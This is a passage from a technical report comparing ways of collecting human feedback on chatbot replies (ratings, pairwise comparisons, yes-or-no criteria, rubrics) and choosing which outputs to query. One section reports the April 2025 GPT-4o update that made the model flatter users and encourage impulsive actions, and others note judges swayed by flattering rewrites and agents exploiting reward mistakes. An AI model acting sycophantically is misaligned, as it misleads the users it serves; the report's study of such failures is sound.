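The fairer method is to convert each rater's scores into choices between the same pairs. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of Chinese painting. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three genres, judged 50 paintings in their genre on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared 612 pairs, with a tie option. All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of the comparisons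 but on only 5.7% of the scores. Once the scores were converted into choices, all five agreed on 28.7%. Well over half of the apparent gap therefore came from comparing agreement on choices with agreement on exact scores.

The remaining gap favours comparisons, and so does a chance-corrected measure (0.37 against 0.31). However, the conversion can lose slight preferences. An expert who thinks one painting slightly better than another may give both a 4, which the conversion records as a tie, even though a direct question would have produced a winner.

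Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. If ten raters all take length as a sign of respect, they will agree and mislead the developer. They might also agree that reply C, with its empty praise, is the best of the four. The painting study may contain an example of such a shared habit. Every expert chose painting A over painting B more than half the time, and one did so 70% of the time. If the software assigned the positions at random, the experts favoured one side of the screen. That shared bias would raise their agreement without improving their judgements.

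Zhao and colleagues also ran a check that comes closer to testing validity. The experts had discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low tiers, and the check measured how often each format put three paintings from different tiers in the order of their tiers. Comparisons did so 92% of the time and ratings 86%. Because the tiers are themselves expert opinion, this is evidence that comparisons better match considered judgement, which is about as much as a test can show in a field like painting.

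### Two formats from the same experts

The same experts used both formats in the painting study, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the format from differences between people. Zhao and colleagues computed a ranking of the paintings for each expert and correlated it with the panel's consensus. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The advantage of comparisons was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, which suggests that comparisons help most when the standard is vague.

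These correlations overstate how much better a single comparison is than a single score. Each expert scored a painting once on each quality but compared it with about 24 others, so the rankings from comparisons average out far more noise. The experts also did all the ratings first and the comparisons after a two-day break, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of this familiarity.

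The experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may come from the paintings, because the three panels judged different genres, but the paintings are unlikely to explain such a wide range in the share of extreme scores.

The experts also differed in how often they called ties when comparing paintings. One never did, another did in about a quarter of cases, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. When shown the same pair again, experts repeated their own answer between 78% and 93% of the time. Circular choices were rare, occurring in at most 4.5% of any expert's triples of paintings.

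The study also timed every answer. The experts' median times were 12 to 46 seconds for a painting and 21 to 28 seconds for a pair, with five questions on each screen. A comparison therefore took roughly as long as a rating, even though it meant looking at two paintings. The forms required at least 5 seconds per painting and 10 per pair, which may have slowed the quickest experts.

In total, however, the comparisons took far longer, at about 108 hours of expert time against about 7 for the ratings. Each expert needed to give only 50 ratings for the 50 paintings, but 50 paintings can form 1,225 pairs. Zhao and colleagues chose to collect half of these, far more than a ranking strictly requires. The time per answer alone doesn't show this difference, and whether the extra hours are worth paying for depends on the developer's budget.

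### When the two formats conflict

The most widely discussed evidence of conflict comes from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which used 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Four Mechanical Turk workers scored each reply from 1 to 7, and four compared the replies in each pair, with the option of calling them equal. Bansal and colleagues combined three people's answers in each format and checked whether the scores and comparisons agreed. The table gives the share of the 500 pairs in each combination.

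| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: reply 1 better | Comparison: reply 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: reply 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: reply 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats matched in only 40.6% of cases (the sum of the diagonal). Bansal and colleagues conclude that the formats can yield contradictory preferences for about 60% of the feedback.

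The two formats matched on only about 41% of pairs, which is poor, since two unrelated sets of answers with the same totals would match about 33% of the time. But most of the mismatches weren't contradictions, because one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. This happened in 45% of all pairs, while the formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2%. Where both formats produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time, against 50% by chance.

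Many of the ties may come from the design of the forms. The comparison form included an instruction to use the "equal" option sparingly, but nothing discouraged workers from giving two replies the same score. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between raters, they also rounded the average of three scores to a whole number, which turns averages of 5.3 and 4.7 into a tie. If they did the same here, rounding created some of the mismatches.

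The study also does not show that people contradict themselves. Zhao and colleagues say the same annotators gave the conflicting answers, but Bansal and colleagues report in their appendix that there were 26 workers, 13 for each format. The mismatches therefore include ordinary differences of opinion between the two groups.

Within the comparison format, a fourth worker agreed with the combined answer of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, the two formats agreed with each other 63.1% of the time, so switching format produced about as much disagreement as switching rater. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares a single worker with a combined answer and the second compares two combined answers. We would expect two combined answers to agree more often, so format may have some real effect.

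But noise alone could account for the 66%. If each format picked the truly better reply 78% of the time, with independent errors, the two would agree in 66% of cases (0.78² + 0.22²) even if they measured the same thing. Bansal and colleagues also found that the conflicts tended to involve closer calls. The higher-rated reply led by an average of 1.58 points when the formats agreed and 1.28 when they conflicted.

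A pilot with repeated questions can tell noise from a real difference between formats. Let r₁ be the share of repeated comparisons on which a rater gives the same answer, and r₂ the share of repeated pairs of scores that give the same winner, leaving ties aside. If the errors are independent, the two formats can agree at most

½ + ½ √((2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1))

of the time. With r₁ at 80% and r₂ at 70%, the maximum is about 74%. A developer who observes 72% has no reason to think that the formats measure different things. A developer who observes 60% on a few hundred pairs does, and should read the conflicting pairs to find out what the difference is.

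### Whether the format of a test favours models trained on it

Bansal and colleagues' other finding is harder to attribute to noise. They had the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo label thousands of replies using both ratings and comparisons, then trained a separate reward model on each type of label. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new prompts. Human workers judged these picks against replies from an older OpenAI model, using both formats.

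When people compared replies, unselected Alpaca replies won 33.9% of the time, picks by the ratings-trained reward model 39.2% and picks by the comparison-trained one 45.1%. When people rated replies, the ratings-trained model improved on unselected replies by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained one by 4.3. Each model therefore beat the other in the format it was trained on, but the gap in the ratings was only 0.7 points, or about four prompts, which is probably too small to tell the two models apart.

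The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. In a version of the experiment with a different kind of reward model, responses chosen by the ratings-trained model won by 47.7% to 42.0% when judged by ratings, while those chosen by the comparison-trained model won by 47.3% to 43.9% when judged by comparisons. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so the reward models could have learned how it tends to judge in each format. Either way, a developer who trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons may be measuring the effects of the format along with the quality of the model. Testing in both formats is an inexpensive way to check for this.

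A later paper, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, confirms the conflict for language models. It reports widespread inconsistency between the scores and choices of every model it tested, particularly on hard questions. For people, the painting study could provide a much cleaner test than Bansal and colleagues' data, because the same experts used both formats. Zhao and colleagues say they will release all the raw judgements, which would let anyone calculate how often each expert's choices contradict their own scores.

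### Why a second reply can change the judgement

People's preferences can depend on how one asks. In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of gambles. Many chose a good chance of a modest prize over a small chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the gamble they had turned down. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988 that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they adjust a number to make two options equal.

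Hsee showed in 1996 that people's preferences also depend on whether they see the options together or separately. In one example, he used two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Few of us know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until we see a dictionary with 20,000, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

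Some faults in chatbot replies are easy to notice in isolation, while others are easier to notice in a comparison. A rater who sees only reply C may not notice that it leaves out the sales forecast, but the omission is obvious next to reply A, which includes it. Mockery like that in reply D is obvious without a second reply. Raters will therefore tend to give more weight to completeness when they compare replies and more weight to visible faults when they rate each one separately.

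One of Bansal and colleagues' examples fits this account. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people and set strict rules on length and wording, which both replies broke. Workers who scored each reply on its own checked it against the rules, and they gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Of the three workers who compared the replies, two preferred the second, and one explained that it turned the task into a riddle while the first was boring. Since both replies had broken the rules, the workers comparing them couldn't use the rules to choose and looked for something else.

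Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two replies shown side by side, and these conflicted with the separate scores in 58% of 500 cases. The answers were scores both times, so the conflicts could come from seeing a second reply or from noise. We can't say how much of the 58% is noise without knowing how often two rounds of separate scores would conflict.

Shah and colleagues suggest a more general reason for the differences: people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. If so, neither format is a degraded version of the other, and the developer has to decide which kind of judgement matters. Users normally see one reply, so separate ratings are closer to their experience. But an omission may harm users even if they don't notice it, and comparisons are more likely to reveal it.

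### Features that distract the judge

Side-by-side presentation can also draw attention to differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four language models as judges. They recorded which of two chatbot replies a judge preferred, told another model to make the losing reply more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts, and asked the judge again. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the judges' direct choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by their scores.

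The 9% isn't enough to show that scores are better, because a format could resist distraction by being insensitive to everything. Tripathi and colleagues therefore tested the judges on how well replies followed formatting instructions, which a program can check. When they made a reply sound more assertive even though it broke the instructions, the two larger judges' choices became much less accurate, particularly if the reply had broken only one or two of the three instructions. The accuracy of their scores hardly changed. When two replies followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores in 85–93% of cases but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons.

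*The Comparative Trap* (2024) reports a similar weakness. On examples designed to mislead, a language-model judge scored 36 when it compared answers, 40 when it also reasoned before choosing, and 52 when it assessed each answer on its own.

These judges were all models, and the results may not fully carry over to people. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' study called 31% of pairs equal even though the form discouraged it, so people seem much more willing to admit a tie than Tripathi and colleagues' models were. But the same mechanism can also affect people. A developer can test for it by adding a few pairs to the pilot in which the worse reply's tone has been polished, then checking which format leads people to favor that reply more often.

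### Designing the two forms

The simplest improvement to a comparison form is to randomise the order of the replies. Suppose a rater picks the left-hand reply 60% of the time when the two are equally good. In the model used earlier, this is equivalent to adding 0.41 to the left-hand reply's latent quality. Reply B, which should beat reply C 73% of the time, will win 80% of the time if it is always on the left and 64% if always on the right. Randomising the positions removes almost all of this bias, and B wins 72% of the time. The developer should also record the positions, since a rater who picks the left-hand reply 70% of the time across hundreds of random pairs needs retraining. Language-model judges can answer each question in both orders, as Bansal and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues had them do.

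A tie option keeps guesses out of the data. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared pairs of conversations with an AI assistant, shown in random order, and marked 39 of 96 pairs as equally good. When they preferred one conversation, their choice matched an automatic measure of correctness in 41 of 57 cases, or 72%. If the form had forced them to choose and they had guessed on the other 39 pairs, we would expect a match rate of 63%.

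The form should define a tie, for example as meaning that the rater would be equally happy to receive either reply. Otherwise raters will invent their own standards, which may be why the painting experts called ties anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. Separate options for "both good" and "both bad" also help; Bansal and colleagues' form combined them in one button. The developer should keep ties in the analysis, because they are evidence that two replies are close in quality. Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model can use them directly.

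Rating forms need clear descriptions of the scale points. Bansal and colleagues' guidelines described only the two ends of their scale, with 1 for a useless or harmful reply and 7 for one the rater could not improve. About 80% of the scores were above the midpoint, which leaves little room to distinguish good replies from very good ones. For respectfulness, a developer might define a 1 as a reply that insults or mocks the user, a 4 as one that is civil but curt, and a 7 as one that takes the user's plan seriously and phrases every criticism with care. Reply D would then be an example of a 1, and reply B an example of a 4. The number of points on the scale also affects training.

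Zhao and colleagues anchored their scale more thoroughly than most. They described all five levels for every quality and gave the experts reference paintings, which stayed available in a side panel throughout the rating phase. The experts' averages still differed by more than a point. The study had no group without these aids, so we don't know how much wider the spread would otherwise have been, but good anchors clearly don't eliminate differences between raters.

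The usual remedy for what remains is to normalise the scores by subtracting each rater's average and, if raters also differ in how much of the scale they use, dividing by that rater's standard deviation. The lenient and strict raters described earlier gave reply A average scores of 5.7 and 4.9. Their averages over all four replies were 4.4 and 3.6, so both placed A 1.3 points above their own average. As with Whitfill and Slocum's prices, this works only if each rater judges a similar mix of outputs, which the developer can arrange by assigning outputs at random.

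Like comparisons, normalised scores don't show whether a whole batch is good enough. A developer who needs to know this should either keep the original scores or correct for each rater's strictness using outputs that more than one rater has scored.

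## Writing yes-or-no questions about a stated concept

Unlike comparisons and normalised scores, a membership query can show whether reply B is respectful enough to send. The developer still has to define the concept, which is the hard part, so the format is less simple than it looks.

### The membership query in theory

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies how a program can learn an unknown concept by questioning someone who knows it. The concept is a set, such as all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the program picks any pair of hands and asks whether it is in the set. The answer is yes or no, which gives the program one bit of information. For example, the answer for a pair of twos against a pair of jacks is no.

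In an equivalence query, the program instead proposes a complete rule and receives either a confirmation or a counterexample. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), which still uses both membership and equivalence queries, notes that a finite number of membership labels generally can't identify the whole concept.

Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly and suggested instead testing the proposed rule on random cases that the expert has classified. If a rule gets at least 5% of cases wrong, the chance that it classifies 59 random cases without an error is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A developer can likewise check a written definition of respectfulness against careful verdicts on 59 randomly drawn replies.

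*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) uses "membership query" differently, for questions about which of two objects a person prefers. This report calls those comparison queries.

### How few answers can locate a threshold

Suppose the developer has 1,000 replies ordered from least to most respectful. A rater judges the replies at the two ends. If both get the same answer, every reply between them would get it too. If the bottom one gets a "no" and the top one a "yes", the rater judges number 500. A "no" there puts the threshold in the upper half, so the next question is about number 750. Each answer halves the remaining range. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) gives the maximum for n items as log₂ n + 2, which is 12 questions for 1,000 replies.

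Binary search relies on correct answers. If each answer were right 90% of the time, all 12 would be right in only 28% of searches, and one early mistake sends the search permanently into the wrong half. Early answers are usually more reliable because they tend to concern replies far from the threshold. The last few concern replies right beside it, where a rater says "yes" about half the time under the model described earlier. Binary search therefore finds a threshold's rough position quickly but can't locate it exactly. Giving the last few replies to several raters shows how wide the uncertain zone is.

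The saving also depends on putting the items in a single order, which isn't possible when a concept depends on two qualities, such as courtesy and candour. Kane and colleagues note that in the worst case the learner must then ask about essentially every item, although adding comparison queries can restore the saving. Angluin describes a similar difficulty with rare cases. If a concept covers exactly one item out of N and nothing distinguishes that item beforehand, the learner may need N − 1 questions, because each "no" eliminates only one item. A developer looking for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies faces much the same difficulty.

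### Questions that people can't answer

Finding a threshold requires cases close to it, and a program can generate them if none exist. Baum and Lang first tested this kind of learning on artificial networks, where a program could supply the answers. In 1992 they tried it with people and handwritten digits. To separate 5s from 7s, the method started with one image of each and searched the blends between them for the point where one digit became the other.

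Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, reports that three standard methods that learned from ordinary labelled images did better, as did a boundary halfway between the two starting images, which needed no human answers. Only a randomly oriented boundary did worse.

The usual explanation is that the questions made no sense. Settles (2009) describes artificial hybrid characters with no natural meaning in *Active Learning Literature Survey*. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report that people gave very inconsistent answers about a blur midway between a 5 and a 7. They add that, according to psychologists, people are typically inconsistent about the exact boundary of a concept.

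But the experiment wasn't a clean test of yes-or-no questions. Bary quotes the original paper, in which Baum and Lang say they expected errors if people had to label one image after another. They instead had people scan through the blends with a mouse and click on the one at the edge of recognisability. This is a strange task, and Bary isn't surprised that the answers were noisy. Bary also objects that the method, unlike its competitors, used no further real images. The result is good evidence against asking people to find a boundary, but weaker evidence against asking them which side of it a given case is on.

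Invented questions can work very well when the answer doesn't come from a person. Settles cites a laboratory robot that ran automatically designed experiments on yeast. The label was whether a mutant thrived in a given growth medium. The materials cost a hundredth as much as with randomly generated experiments.

Many researchers responded to the digit experiment by choosing their questions from real examples. Angluin and colleagues let the person answer "I don't know" and allowed the finished rule to classify those cases either way. Bary, building on work by Awasthi and others, proposes making a small change to a real example. A developer could take reply B and add a sentence thanking the user for sharing the plan. The edited reply is still something a chatbot might write, and if a rater's answer changes, the developer knows that the added sentence caused it.

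Generative models have made it much easier to invent readable examples, and *Active learning for data streams* (2023) suggests using such models to construct queries. Evidence that people can judge the results is harder to find. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018), for example, describes a method for inventing sentences, but a trained classifier labelled them instead of a person.

### Labelling hypothetical behaviour

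*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, which uses invented queries to teach an agent which situations are unsafe without first letting it get into them. ReQueST generates short hypothetical episodes from a model of the environment. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, which amounts to answering a membership query with three possible answers.

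The program searches for episodes on which several reward models disagree, episodes with very high or very low predicted reward, and episodes unlike anything the user has labelled. The high-reward episodes are useful because some will turn out to be bad, and the user can then correct the reward model before an agent exploits the mistake.

In one test, Reddy and colleagues deliberately made the test conditions differ from the training conditions. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap that it rarely came near in training. With ReQueST, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. When methods took their questions from the training environment instead, their agents failed 75% of the time. When test and training conditions matched, questions about real episodes worked as well as ReQueST's or better.

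The "users" who labelled episodes in these experiments were programs, which can label an absurd episode as easily as a realistic one. Even so, Reddy and colleagues ran into a version of the digit problem in a car-racing game, where their method produced incomprehensible episodes until they started each one from a real state of the game. Realistic episodes gave the best results in that game, while the navigation task required episodes that were impossible in the training environment.

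*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later tested ReQueST with human contractors. Its agent collected objects in a 3D world and behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

### One rule at a time

The more pressing problem for chatbots was choosing which concept to ask about. Earlier projects had often relied on a general verdict of safe or unsafe. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) instead set out 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Glaese and colleagues thought umbrella terms like "toxicity" could be ambiguous, so they based their rules on finer definitions and kept each one short enough to understand on its own.

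In a study by Glaese and colleagues, each participant saw one rule, tried to get a chatbot to break it, and then said whether it had. The researchers trained a model on these answers to predict violations, and they used its predictions, along with reward models based on comparisons, to train the chatbot Sparrow. When participants tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it broke that rule in 8% of conversations. This figure doesn't show how often Sparrow followed all 23 rules in a conversation. The participants judging violations had also just tried to provoke them, which may have affected what they counted as a violation.

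Raters sometimes disagreed even after considering a reply properly. Glaese and colleagues say that raters often lacked the knowledge to check a reply against its evidence, and that some requirements were ambiguous or under-specified. For example, their rule against financial advice has an exception for general questions about investment. Reply A tells the bicycle-shop owner what a bad forecast means for the loan, and two careful raters could disagree about whether that is financial advice, because the exception doesn't cover business plans.

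### Using a language model to find the edge cases

The people who write a rule may not foresee such cases. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 look for these cases by questioning users, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). In one version GPT-4 invented edge cases for the user to judge, in another it asked general yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open questions. Only the first version uses membership queries in the strict sense. "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" has a yes-or-no answer but is about a whole category rather than a single case.

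The study had 388 participants, who either spent five minutes with one of these methods or specified their preferences in a more conventional way, for example by writing a short description. The topics were which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers.

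The yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written descriptions on all three topics, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral topic. For email addresses, only the invented edge cases did significantly better than asking the user nothing. Participants generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the exact margins matter less than the reason the descriptions led to worse predictions.

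One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted "user@domain.edu", contradicting their own rule. Another, asked about taking bread from a large corporation to feed a family, said that this would probably be acceptable but that stealing to get back at the corporation would not. A bare "yes" would not have shown that the answer depended on motive.

### Rubrics and checklists

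Sparrow had one list of rules for every conversation, whereas the rubrics and checklists that became popular in 2025 contain criteria written for a particular prompt. For *HealthBench*, OpenAI's test of how well models handle medical conversations (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. People write these membership queries, but a language model answers most of them by deciding whether a reply meets the criterion.

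Developers can also train on such lists. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues extracted a checklist from each user instruction and had AI judges and small programs check replies against it. Of the methods they compared, only theirs improved a seven-billion-parameter model on every benchmark, including a three-point gain in win rate on Arena-Hard.

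But a total score can hide a failure. Reply D names the flaw in the sales forecast and could earn points for accuracy, relevance and brevity while mocking the user. A developer who uses a rubric to decide what to release should therefore separate the criteria that every reply must meet from those where a strength on one can make up for a weakness on another.

### Writing the question

"Is this reply respectful?" is a weak question because it leaves the rater to decide what counts as respectful. A better one is "Does the reply insult, mock or belittle the user? Blunt criticism of the plan does not count." A "yes" here means a violation, so the developer should word any other rules so that "yes" means a violation there too, to avoid mistakes.

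The form should include clear examples of replies that violate the rule and replies that comply. Reply D is a clear violation. Reply B is the best example of compliance, because it is curt but directs its criticism at the plan. Raters would learn little from Reply A, since it would pass under almost any rule. As the participant who accepted the ".edu" address shows, the developer should also judge a few dozen real replies before settling the wording, and change either the rule or the verdict wherever the two conflict.

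Raters also need a way to say they cannot tell, preferably with separate options for "I lack the information" and "the rule doesn't settle this". The first calls for more context or a more knowledgeable rater, and the second for a better rule. Angluin and colleagues could let their finished rule classify the "I don't know" cases either way, but a developer has to send a reply or withhold it. The developer should therefore explicitly choose a default for unclear cases, which will probably be stricter for medical advice than for tone.

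Finally, the form should ask raters which feature decided their answer, for example by having them highlight the relevant words. Suppose one rater says that reply C belittles the user and another says that it doesn't. If the first has highlighted "brave idea", the developer can see that the rater found the praise patronising and can add a line about such praise to the rule. This information can also help with training. Bary asked people labelling the sentiment of tweets for more than the label, and got better results with fewer examples.

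Training the raters is worthwhile too. Glaese and colleagues used an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks, though some disagreement remained.

### What it costs to split a concept

Specific criteria are easier to judge than a broad concept, but each one adds a chance of error. Suppose the developer replaces "respectful" with five criteria and a rater judges each with 90% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the rater gets all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

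Asking three raters each question and taking the majority answer improves accuracy. The majority is right when at least two of the three raters are right, which happens with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%. All five majority answers are then right 87% of the time, but each reply requires 15 answers instead of five.

| Number of criteria | All answers right, one rater | All answers right, majority of three |
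|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 73% | 92% |
| 5 | 59% | 87% |
| 10 | 35% | 75% |

For a release decision, the type of error matters more than the number of errors. If a reply must meet all five criteria, a single rater will wrongly reject 41% of acceptable replies. A reply that breaks exactly one criterion passes only if the rater misses that violation and judges the other four criteria correctly, which happens 6.6% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁴). With three raters, these figures fall to 13% and 2.5%. Splitting a concept and requiring every part therefore makes the test strict, which may suit a safety rule but would be wasteful for a matter of style. A single overall question with 80% accuracy would wrongly reject only 20% of acceptable replies, but it would also pass 20% of unacceptable ones.

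The independence assumption is doubtful because all the raters see the same wording. Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from ambiguities that mislead all three raters in the same way. The chance that all five majority answers are right is about 74%, not 87%. Adding raters can raise it to at most 77% (0.95⁵), so going higher requires clearer questions.

Errors may also be correlated across criteria. A rater who dislikes a reply may mark it down on everything, which concentrates the mistakes in a few replies and leaves more of the others free of error. The chance that one rater gets all five answers right could then be as high as 90%, but the developer learns little more from five closely correlated answers than from one. So it makes sense to keep only criteria that raters can judge separately and that could change the decision.

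### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons avoid this work because they name no concept, but the developer then has to guess what each answer was about. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

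In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. It describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift.

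The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, so the episode can't show that thumbs data alone would have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI also says that small-scale user tests had looked positive and that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. For the bicycle-shop plan, such an evaluation could include the question "Does the reply praise the plan without mentioning a serious flaw?" Any rater who had noticed the forecast would answer "yes" for Reply C, even one who had enjoyed the compliment.

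## Choosing which outputs to ask about

Even a well-written question wastes a rater's time if the developer asks it about the wrong outputs. Suppose the developer has 1,000 prompts from people with business plans, and the chatbot writes 16 replies to each. Each prompt has 120 pairs of replies, so there are 120,000 possible comparisons, and the budget covers perhaps 3,000. Active learning is the field that studies how to choose which ones to ask about. In a typical set-up, a program trains a model on the answers so far, uses it to choose the next questions, and repeats when the new answers arrive. Most of the research is about comparisons, but the same rules work for ratings and membership queries.

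### From random choice to expected information gain

Random sampling gives every pair the same chance of being chosen. It needs no model, and it covers different kinds of prompt in proportion to how often they occur in the pool. But it wastes many questions on pairs like A and D, where A wins 95% of the time and one more answer adds almost no information. It also seldom turns up rare faults.

Uncertainty sampling avoids questions whose answers the developer can already predict. The developer trains a reward model on the answers so far, then asks about the pairs in which each output's predicted chance of winning is closest to 50%. For membership queries, the developer asks about the outputs closest to the threshold, so the binary search described earlier is uncertainty sampling with a rater who never makes mistakes. The method goes wrong because it selects for unpredictable answers, and some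 answers are unpredictable however much the developer already knows.

Suppose the developer isn't sure whether raters take "respectful" to mean candid or courteous, and considers the two hypotheses equally likely. If it means candid, the curt but honest reply B beats the flattering reply C 90% of the time. If it means courteous, B wins only 10% of the time, so the average prediction is 50%. Now compare reply B with a copy of itself that has one comma moved. The prediction is 50% under both hypotheses, so the average is again 50%. Uncertainty sampling therefore ranks the two pairs equally, even though an answer about B and C would be strong evidence of what raters mean and an answer about the comma would provide none.

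The developer can instead train several reward models on the same answers, each from a different random starting point, and ask about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. If two such models matched the two hypotheses, their predictions would be 80 points apart for B and C but identical for B and its copy, so the rule would choose B and C. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) call their version of this rule infomax in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They point out that it can use questions to refine the score of a reply that earlier answers have already shown to be poor. Models trained on the same data can also share a mistake. They then agree on the pairs that would expose it, so the rule skips those pairs.

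Volume removal, which has been popular in robotics, picks the question whose answer should eliminate as much of the space of hypotheses as possible. With two options and an average prediction of p, the score is 2p(1 − p). This depends only on the average, so it ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score. Answering such a question halves the weight of every hypothesis, which counts as removing volume even though the hypotheses' relative probabilities don't change. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the method has worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to stop at one that scores slightly lower and is more useful.

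Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that an answer will bring. For a two-way choice it is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each hypothesis's prediction),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. The first term measures how unsure the developer is about the answer. The second measures how undecided the rater would be even if the developer knew their preferences. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

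For B and C, the first term is H(50%) = 1 and the second is 0.47, because H(90%) and H(10%) are both 0.47. The answer therefore gives 0.53 bits of information. We can check this by looking at the hypotheses instead. If B wins, the probability that "respectful" means candid rises from 50% to 90%, and the uncertainty about the hypotheses falls from 1 bit to 0.47. For B and its copy, both terms are 1, so the answer gives no information. The table adds two more pairs.

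| Chance that the first reply wins, under each hypothesis | Average prediction | Difference | Volume removal score | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 80 points | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 60% and 40% | 50% | 20 points | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |
| 99% and 79% | 89% | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.09 bits |

The last two pairs produce the same disagreement, but the lopsided pair is three times as useful because raters answer it more consistently. Uncertainty sampling and volume removal would both rank it last, below a question from which the developer can learn nothing.

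The calculation works only if the list of hypotheses includes the right one. If raters actually take "respectful" to mean brief, the developer will become steadily more confident in one of two wrong answers. The method also plans only one question ahead. Under idealised conditions, however, a theorem that Bıyık and colleagues apply guarantees that questions chosen this way will yield at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence a third as long.

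### Optimal design and dueling bandits

Optimal experimental design, a method from classical statistics, can be used to choose which pairs of replies to ask about. The developer describes each pair by a list of numbers, such as how much the two replies differ in length or warmth, and assumes that the gap in latent quality between them is a weighted sum of those numbers. The developer can then estimate in advance how much each answer would narrow the range of plausible weights. D-optimal design picks the set of pairs that leaves the smallest overall region of plausible weights. G-optimal design picks the set that minimises the largest remaining uncertainty about any one pair's gap.

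Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both criteria measure how wide a range of uncertainty is but not where it lies. If the gap between two replies is somewhere between 1 and 5, the range is wide, but we already know which reply is better. If the gap is between −0.3 and 0.5, either reply could be better, even though the range is narrow. Their method divides the uncertainty about each gap by its estimated size, which steers questions towards near-ties. They report that it needs fewer labels than existing methods on real preference data.

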